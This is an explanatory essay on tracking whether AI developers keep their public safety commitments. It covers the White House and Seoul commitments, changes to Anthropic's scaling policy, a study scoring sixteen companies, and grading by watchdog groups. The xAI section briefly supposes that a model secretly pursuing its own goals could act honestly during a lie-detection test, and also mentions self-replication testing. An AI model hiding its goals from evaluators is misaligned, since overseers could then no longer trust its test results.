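# Designing credible public track records for AI developers' commitments

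## What a record of AI developers' promises contains and what it must do

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety, including promises to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, guard their models against theft and, in some cases, stop development if a model becomes too dangerous to handle. Most of these promises carried no penalty for breaking them. Outside groups have begun to record what each company promised and check whether it kept its promises.

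A *commitment* is a public statement by a developer that it will or will not do something that can in principle be checked. A *tracker* is a person or body, independent of the developer, that records commitments and judges whether the developer kept them. A *verdict* is the tracker's judgement on one commitment: kept, broken, changed, or cannot be determined. A developer's *track record* is the dated list of commitments, evidence and verdicts that a tracker publishes for it.

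### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on each major model, research societal risks, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. All eight commitments were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

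The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight companies that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. A third phase of signing brought the total to sixteen.

The next set of promises came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several, including Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, G42 and Zhipu, were from outside the United States. Each organisation promised to publish a *safety framework* before the following summit, in France. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the framework had to set thresholds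 beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Four more companies signed later.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical one names a capability, such as giving a person with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. It describes the tests that would reveal the capability, the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting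 deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Companies are still making new promises. On September 30, 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, built around independent audits and internal controls. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

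Some outside assessments grade the content of such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A tracker instead checks whether the developer did what it promised, however modest the promise. Both are needed, because a company can have a perfect record by promising very little.

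### Four kinds of promise

How hard a promise is to judge depends mostly on its form.

A promise to deliver something by a set date is the easiest kind to judge. The clearest example is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit. Anyone could check on the day of the summit whether the document existed, though people could still disagree about what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, noted that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

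Other promises describe a standing practice, something the developer will do every time an occasion arises. In the sixth White House commitment, for example, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope." Each release tests the promise again, so a verdict of "kept" is never final. The scope is also ambiguous. The White House text covers only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Two honest scorers could reach opposite verdicts on the same release if they interpret "current" differently. If it means July 2023, almost every flagship model released since is covered, but if it means the day of release, a company would not have to publish a report for a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best.

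The most important safety promises are conditional, taking the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Signatories at Seoul agreed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. In its framework, Meta writes "we will stop development" for a model that reaches its critical risk threshold and cannot be made safe. In the best-known example, Anthropic (2023) committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures their capabilities called for. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

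To judge a conditional promise, a tracker has to determine whether the condition came true and whether the developer then acted. Usually only the developer has the evidence on the condition, and even that may not be enough to tell whether it was met. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A tracker with less access will often have to answer "cannot be determined", or report that nothing has yet triggered the promise.

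Some promises are aspirations too vague to judge. In the eighth White House commitment, companies agreed to support AI development that can help meet "society's greatest challenges". Nothing a company did, short of closing, would clearly break that promise. The seventh includes a general commitment to "protecting children", which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) singled out as vague when it scored the sixteen signatories. A tracker can list such statements but should not give them verdicts.

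A nonbinding goal can still be specific enough to check. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals, by its own description, "are not hard commitments", but many of them are easy to check. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done so. A tracker should not call a missed Roadmap goal a broken promise, but it can hold Anthropic to its firm promise to report publicly whether it met the goals.

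### What one entry holds

An entry in a track record needs eight parts. The table fills them in for Anthropic's promise to pause.

| Part | What it holds | Example: Anthropic's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The developer's own sentence, in full | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", followed by the condition |
| Date | When the promise took effect | September 19, 2023 |
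| Scope | The models and risks it covers | Future, more powerful versions of Claude; catastrophic risks only |
| Deadline | A date, an interval or a trigger | No date; the trigger is a model that outruns Anthropic's ability to follow the matching safety procedures |
| Evidence | Documents that bear on the verdict, with saved copies | Test results and safeguards reports, largely Anthropic's own |
| Verdict | Kept, broken, changed or cannot be determined | Changed, as of February 24, 2026 |
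| Company's reply | The developer's answer, in its own words or a fair summary | If one developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe |
| Later versions | Each amendment, with its date and the stated reason | Version 2.0 (2024) kept a bar on training or deploying models without adequate safeguards; version 3.0 (2026) made the main delay commitments depend on competitors |

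The exact wording matters because a small difference can determine whether a promise was kept. Many readers would remember the promise in the table as "Anthropic will pause if its models become dangerous". The actual trigger was a gap between capability and safeguards, so a dangerous model with the required safeguards would not have required a pause.

The record needs a separate line for scope, partly because the same text can bind very different companies. The 2025 study of the White House commitments noted that all sixteen signatories made essentially the same promises despite having different business models and roles in the supply chain, so some commitments made little sense for some companies. A tracker that ignores this will mark a company down for failing to do something that never applied to it.

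A careless tracker is most likely to leave out the last line of the table. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, the company will delay development as needed if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases it says that it would strongly consider a pause, which is much weaker than promising one. The 2023 version made an unconditional promise, so a reader needs both versions to learn that the promise was made and that it no longer stands.

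Whether an amendment counts as "changed" or "broken" should depend on when it is made. A developer that openly amends a promise before its condition arises has changed the promise, while one that amends it afterwards to escape it has broken it, whatever the new text says. A tracker needs dated copies to tell these apart. Anthropic lists its past versions on its website, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, and METR's *Published company policies* keeps a separate index from version 1.0 to version 3.4. The outside copy matters more, since a company can edit its own archive. Copies can also go out of date. AGORA collected its text of the Seoul commitments in September 2024 and warns that it may no longer be current, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added signatories in February 2025.

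An entry should include the developer's reply, as a small case from Anthropic's first year under its policy shows. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. An entry that recorded only "broken" would be correct, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. The full entry would show that the lapse was trivial and voluntarily disclosed, and that the company relaxed the rule it had just broken.

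### Three tests of a track record

A track record is *accurate* if its verdicts match what the developer did. The tracker can err by missing a broken promise or by reporting a kept promise as broken (a false positive).

*Resistance to manipulation* means that the verdicts stay accurate even when the developer tries to influence them. A developer can word its promises loosely or amend them quietly. It can also withhold evidence, which is easy when the promise doesn't provide for any. According to the 2025 study, only the sixth White House commitment gave the public any way to verify what companies had done. Finally, a developer can bias the tracker's judgement in its favour by becoming the tracker's funder, main source of information or likely next employer, which is known as *capture*.

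The third test is *consequence*. A "broken" verdict has to hurt the developer in some way, whether through customers, employees, investors or the law. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the commitments contained no enforcement terms, but that the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a company that broke such a public promise, under its Section 5 authority over unfair and deceptive practices. A tracker cannot impose such a penalty, but it can supply the evidence for one.

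### When keeping a promise pays

A short calculation connects the three tests. Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a promise, for instance by releasing a model a month earlier, and loses *L* whenever the tracker gives it a "broken" verdict. Let *d* be the probability that the tracker gives this verdict when the developer broke its promise, and *f* the probability that it does so when the developer kept it.

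A developer that breaks the promise can expect *g* − *dL*. One that keeps it can expect −*fL*, because even a keeper runs some risk of a wrongful verdict. Keeping the promise is at least as good when −*fL* ≥ *g* − *dL*, which rearranges to

(*d* − *f*)*L* ≥ *g*.

If *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, in any common unit, and the tracker catches half of all broken promises (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly accuses one in ten developers that keep theirs (*f* = 0.1), the left side is (0.5 − 0.1) × 40 = 16. This exceeds 10, so the record deters promise-breaking. If the tracker becomes careless and wrongly accuses three in ten, while still catching half of all broken promises, the left side falls to (0.5 − 0.3) × 40 = 8, and the record no longer deters. The developer then breaks its promise because keeping it protects it less from being accused.

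Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between *d* and *f*. A tracker that condemns everybody or picks its verdicts at random has no gap, and no penalty is large enough to make it work. When the gap is positive but small, a larger penalty can make up for it. In the careless case, *L* would have to rise from 40 to 50.

Developers also have a third option, which is to manipulate the record. Suppose the developer in the first example can spend 2 on hiding evidence to cut its chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2. Breaking the promise and hiding the evidence then yields 10 − 2 − 8 = 0, while keeping the promise yields −4, so the record no longer deters the developer from breaking it.

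The model treats *L* as fixed, but readers who catch a tracker in several wrongful verdicts will probably stop believing it, which also lowers *L*. The model also leaves out the decision whether to make a promise at all. A developer that keeps its promise still loses *fL* on average, or 4 in the first example, whereas one that promised nothing checkable loses nothing, so wrongful verdicts push companies towards vaguer promises. The condition is hardest to satisfy for promises to stop development, because *g* may be enormous if rivals carry on and *d* is low when the evidence is inside the company.

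### Why a good scorer still accuses the wrong companies

Even a tracker that deters well can publish many false accusations, because most developers may be keeping most of their promises. Suppose developers have made 100 promises and kept 80, and a good tracker detects 80% of broken promises (*d* = 0.8) but wrongly marks 10% of kept promises as broken (*f* = 0.1). It will catch 16 of the 20 broken promises and wrongly mark 8 of the 80 kept ones as broken, so a third of its 24 "broken" verdicts will be wrong.

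The share of accusations that are false rises as developers keep more of their promises. If they kept 95 of the 100 promises, the same tracker would on average make 4 correct accusations and 9.5 false ones. Better detection helps little. In the original case, a tracker that caught all 20 broken promises would still make 28 accusations, 8 of them false.

Demanding stronger evidence before calling a promise broken helps much more, though the tracker then misses more real breaches. If a stricter standard lowers *d* from 0.8 to 0.6 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.02, the tracker makes 12 correct accusations and, on average, 1.6 false ones, so about 12% of its "broken" verdicts are wrong. With *L* = 40, the deterrent falls only from 28 to 23.2, still more than twice the gain of 10. These figures are invented, and a real tracker would have to measure its own error rates, for example by having two people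 score the same promises separately and then checking a sample of verdicts against evidence from the companies. The example still supports answering "cannot be determined" when the evidence is thin, and showing a company the draft verdict before publishing it.

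## Sixteen companies scored against their White House commitments

The White House set up no way to monitor the voluntary commitments it secured from AI companies in 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked the companies' conduct against them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no questions, or *indicators*, and answered each one for all sixteen companies, producing 480 scores. They also published a justification for every score, so outsiders can retrace the work and find mistakes.

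### From eight promises to thirty questions

Each indicator comes from a phrase in the commitments. The researchers split the seventh commitment, for instance, into four indicators: trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. A phrase such as "empowering trust and safety teams" is too vague to score on its own, so they also wrote criteria for each indicator, which together form the study's *rubric*. Only Google and Inflection earned the trust-and-safety point, which required a company to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

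The researchers used only what each company had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controlled its score by deciding what to publish. They read blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, then ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and reviewed the documents it returned.

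For questions about a particular model, the assessment covered only one flagship per company, such as OpenAI's o1, Meta's Llama 3.3 or Microsoft's Phi-4. That is a small sample for judging an ongoing commitment such as public reporting, because a good report on one flagship doesn't show whether the company reported well on its other models.

The table adds up the published scores by commitment. The row for model weights includes three points that Palantir received automatically.

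| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
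| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

Because every indicator counts equally, the commitment to public reporting has more than three times the weight of the commitment to reward people for finding flaws. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53% to 49%.

### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Of the sixteen companies, only these six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. IBM scored highest of those ten, with 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

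The rubric accounts for a little of this gap. It gives companies one point for sharing non-public safety information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum where members share information about risks. All six members earned both points, and the evidence for both of OpenAI's points was its membership of the Forum. Without these two indicators, the gap is still about 30 percentage points. The rest could reflect better conduct or better documentation, since large developers that sell frontier models probably publish more about them anyway.

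The study also found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed that September. But six of those seven were Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early probably mattered less than being the kind of company that joined the Forum.

Apple's score also needs a caveat because the company signed in July 2024 and had only about five months to act and publish before the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen.

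### When silence counts as failure

A company scored 0 whenever the search found no document good enough to prove that it had kept its promise. Since only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, a zero for the security of model weights could mean poor security, or good security that the company hasn't disclosed. Secrecy can be sensible, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. A tracker would therefore have to mark many of the study's 224 zeros "cannot be determined" rather than count them all as broken promises.

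Some companies scored 0 even though they had published something relevant. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored 0 because it didn't make clear whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the commitment requires. Palantir also scored 0, because the researchers found no evidence that it had done any red-teaming. The percentages don't show this difference, though the written justifications do. A third possible score, for "some evidence, but not enough", would have shown it in the scores too.

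There is a good argument for the strict rule. The company can supply the evidence much more easily than anyone else can find it, and giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt rewards them for disclosing nothing. Companies could clearly disclose something about security, because at least one met each of the three indicators on model weights. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI described the system that controls access to its weights.

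A company could raise its score just by describing its existing practices in a blog post. The 53% average therefore measures how much the companies had documented. The study did not test whether those documents were accurate, so the companies may have done more or less than the average suggests.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company can keep a promise by continuing what it already did. Salesforce, for example, earned its child-protection point for its role in a task force, and the source was an announcement from 2019, before the White House commitments.

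### Points for models that do not exist

The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images. Automatic points raised this figure, because the researchers gave all four points to the eight of the sixteen companies that had no flagship model producing audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84%.

These automatic points made up a large part of some totals. Scale AI scored 11 out of 30 (37%), but four of those points were for marking content that its flagship system does not produce. On the other 26 indicators, it earned 7 points (27%). Apple had models that produce audio and images, and it earned none of the four points. Without those models, it would have scored 8 points instead of 4.

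A tracker can avoid this by marking an indicator "not applicable" and leaving it out of the total. It still has to decide which promises apply to which company, and it should publish those decisions because they can affect a score as much as the evidence does.

### Conduct that could not cost a point

The rubric did not deduct points for contrary conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It kept the point even though, as the researchers note, end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the White House text gave them no way to weigh a company's practices as a whole.

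Deducting the point would also have been a problem, because encryption protects privacy, which the same commitment promises to advance. A scorer would have to weigh that benefit against the encryption's harm. It would be safer to record the encryption next to the point as contrary evidence and let readers judge.

The ban on outside evidence also protected companies. In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch. He said OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with its models. The White House study still gave OpenAI the point for including AI systems, on the grounds that it had expanded the bounty to cover model issues. The study cited OpenAI's own 2023 announcement,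 which predated Stein-Perlman's criticism and so could not rebut it. The point may still be defensible, since he also thought the promise was so vague that a bounty with many exclusions arguably satisfied it. But the stated reason looks doubtful, and a scorer who had read the article would have known to check it.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. The study could not use that report, and it gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming on the basis of its published documents, chiefly the system card for o1. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.)

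Outside evidence sometimes supported the study's scores. Transformer found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a risk that the commitments name. The study likewise gave only Anthropic and OpenAI the point for covering all the listed risks. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That answer would not have earned the point, but readers who saw only a score of 0 would not learn about the testing Meta described.

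### How often two scorers agreed

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The research team called this "substantial agreement", but two scorers would agree about half the time if each awarded points at random to 53% of items, the same rate as in the final scores. Both would award the point on 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of items and both would withhold it on 0.47 × 0.47 = 22%.

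*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The estimate for these two scorers is about halfway between. A common rule of thumb calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and reserves "substantial" for higher ones. The estimate uses the final scores because the study does not report how often each scorer awarded a point, but differences in those rates would change it little. If one scorer had awarded points 45% of the time and the other 60%, kappa would be 0.52.

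The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven per company. Seven points out of 30 is more than 20 percentage points, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. All four researchers discussed each disagreement and settled on a final score, which probably removed some errors. Even so, the order of companies separated by a single point, such as Anthropic and Google, means very little. The gap between the Forum's members and everyone else is much more reliable, because random scoring errors would have to repeatedly favour the same six companies to produce it.

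The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven documentation. They also refined their criteria as they found disagreements, so two new scorers who started with the finished rubric might agree more often. Higher agreement would not necessarily make the scores more accurate, because two people who read the same OpenAI announcement can easily make the same mistake about its bug bounty.

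### Errors in the published scores

The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, while the results section of the conference version gives 22.9%. Sixteen companies with three indicators each could earn 48 points in total, so 17% corresponds to 8 points and 22.9% to 11. The 8 points consist of two each for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one each for Amazon and Google.

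The other three points are Palantir's. In the study's appendix, the researchers give Palantir full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. The 22.9% average is correct under that rule, but the researchers did not update the rest of the paper to match. The results section still lists eleven companies with zero and none with full marks, although with the default points ten companies have zero and Palantir has full marks.

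Palantir's overall score is also out of date. The paper lists it as 11 points (36.7%), but the appendix gives 14 (46.7%). The correction would move Palantir from a five-way tie just above Apple to tenth place. However, Palantir did nothing to earn the three extra points, so it may not deserve them.

In a separate error, one version of the text gave Microsoft the same score as OpenAI, 83.3%, while the accompanying table listed it at 73%. The conference version uses 73%.

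None of these errors changes the study's main findings. But a tracker that publishes verdicts on named companies will contain similar errors, and those companies have a strong incentive to look for them.

### Letting the companies answer

The study's method gave companies no chance to see or contest their scores before publication. They might well have responded, since six of the seven original signatories replied when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked them in 2024, for an MIT Technology Review article, how they had met their commitments. Given the chance, Salesforce could have explained in a short email what its 19 red-teaming exercises covered.

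A *right of reply* lets the judged company see a verdict, contest it and have its answer published, but the tracker doesn't have to agree. The researchers had already rejected some of the companies' public claims, including Meta's claim that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. They gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

The study adapted its method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment of how openly AI developers describe their models, the resources used to build them, and how the models are used. Klyman and Bommasani work on both projects. The index's first edition, in 2023, ranked ten developers on 100 indicators. It included the scoring protocol and a justification for each score, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

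The next edition relied on developers for much of its evidence. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information, which no search of public documents could have found, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If the White House study missed evidence at the same rate, it would have lacked relevant information on about five of its 30 indicators for a typical company. This estimate is rough because the two projects use different indicators and new information does not always earn a point.

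The Index also published a separate report for each developer with what that developer had said, so anyone can challenge the evidence. If a tracker changes a score based on a private conversation, readers have to trust both the company and the tracker.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers thirteen companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven submitted reports on their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The Index team prepared the reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

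This arrangement keeps uncooperative companies in the ranking, but it may favour those that take part, since a company knows where to find its own evidence. That is arguably fair in a transparency index, because a company that won't describe its model is not being transparent. But a company can keep a promise without answering the tracker's emails, so a tracker that records promises should say which entries had the company's help and avoid treating a refusal as proof of a breach.

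Evidence alone cannot settle every dispute over a score. Salesforce could document all 19 exercises and still disagree with the scorer about whether they amount to the red-teaming it promised. Someone, preferably not the original scorer, then has to decide what the promise means. In the White House study, the two scorers and their two co-authors settled every disagreement themselves. The Index has an advisory board that discusses with the team how to measure transparency, compute scores and communicate findings, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Advice on rubric design is useful, but a company that contests its score needs a ruling on its own case.

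The Index offers some evidence on whether scoring changes behaviour. Bommasani et al. attribute much of the rise in scores in 2024 to information that developers disclosed during the scoring process, and conclude that the Index probably contributed to greater transparency. The average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, but the team had changed the indicators that year (Stanford University, 2025), so the fall doesn't show that companies became more secretive. A tracker that revises its rubric should score at least some companies under both versions to keep its results comparable.

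Stanford University also found that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Companies evidently will publish more when a scorer asks them to. But openness is still not the norm after three editions of the Index, and a developer gives up far less by publishing a document than by delaying a model.

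## The Seoul tracker and the AI Safety Index

The White House study scored each company once, on evidence up to a fixed date. Two other groups have tried to follow AI developers over time. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, and the Future of Life Institute, a much larger nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. Both give companies letter grades. Journalists and officials can easily repeat these grades, but each one combines several different judgements.

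### Report cards for the Seoul promise

The sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had to publish their safety frameworks by February 10, 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris. That day Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, published a report card for each company online. On the forum LessWrong, he asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, as implemented.

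Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, which implies that the other six had. Yet the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies received an F. The grades evidently measured the quality of the frameworks as well as compliance.

The press release left out Johnston's caution, and so did at least one official body that cited the tracker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, states that the tracker found six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six short of the promise.

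The first version also contained a false positive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Johnston's post that xAI did have a policy, although he had trouble finding it, and that the entry on Google DeepMind omitted a recent update to its framework. Both companies had published their documents close to the deadline, when a tracker is most likely to be missing something. Johnston could probably have avoided both errors by emailing the companies and waiting a few days.

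Johnston also runs software that checks AI companies' websites for unannounced changes. In January 2025 Johnston reported that OpenAI had quietly changed the system card for its o1 model to acknowledge that its outside testers had examined a different version from the one it released. OpenAI dated the addition December 19, but according to Johnston it first appeared in archived copies between January 6 and 7. This kind of evidence is harder to dispute than a grade because anyone can check it by comparing two saved copies.

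### xAI's missed date

On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft. It covered only models not yet in development, and its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. xAI added, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months."

That gave the company until May 10. On May 14, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the Midas Project had flagged the missed deadline. xAI published the new version on August 20, 102 days late. In the meantime, it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted in July.

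xAI's record is unusually easy to check because two dated documents supply nearly all the evidence, but a tracker has to separate two promises. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds by February 10, and xAI arguably broke that promise by publishing a draft full of placeholders. xAI set the May date itself, and a strict reader could object that "we plan to" expresses only an intention. A fair entry would quote those words and record that xAI missed the date and delivered 102 days later. A one-word label would not be enough, because "broken" would have become misleading in August and "kept" would hide that xAI released Grok 4 before it had a final framework.

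The framework xAI eventually published was also weak, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he criticised the company's main test for the risk of losing control of a model. xAI would accept the risk if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. He argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could behave honestly during such a test. If he was right, xAI kept its promise to publish an update without doing much to reduce the risk.

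### How the Institute produces its grades

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

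The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026 and gave what it had to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

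The table compares these results with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
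| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large in both editions, but smaller differences mean much less. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and in one passage of the report the Institute still gives it a C+. The Institute also highlighted Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score improved, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the scores of the companies around it fell.

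Some of these changes may not reflect the companies' conduct. Between the two editions, the Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It kept the other 35 indicators, which makes the editions easier to compare, but it did not publish scores for both years under the same rules.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is dated June 30, nearly four weeks after the evidence cut-off, so the D that xAI received in July was for an older framework. Any tracker needs a cut-off, but it should print the date beside the grade.

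### What averaging and confidentiality hide

Averaging limits how much a single harsh reviewer can lower a company's score. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one grades a company a full letter too low, the domain score falls by 1/7, or about 0.14, and the overall score by 0.02. However, OpenAI was only 0.02 away from a C+. The effect is larger in domains with fewer reviewers, and the Institute does not report how many graded each one.

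An average also hides disagreement, since two Cs produce the same score as an A and an F. The reviewers did sometimes disagree. On governance, for example, some found too little evidence to assess DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Nobody outside the Institute can tell how far apart their grades were.

The Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential. This makes it easier for reviewers to give an honest F to a company that might take legal action against them, or from which they may want research funding or access to models. But confidentiality also protects reviewers who favour a company or hold a grudge against one, and it prevents outsiders from calculating inter-rater agreement, which they can do for the White House study.

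The Institute could fix much of this by publishing the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain. Releasing every grade under a code name would be riskier, because readers know who the seven reviewers are and might guess which grades are whose.

### Kept promises, good promises and safe companies

A grade can measure whether a company kept its promise, whether the promise was any good, or whether the company is safe. The Index mostly measures the last two. Only one of its 37 indicators, on the Seoul commitments, explicitly measures whether companies kept a promise.

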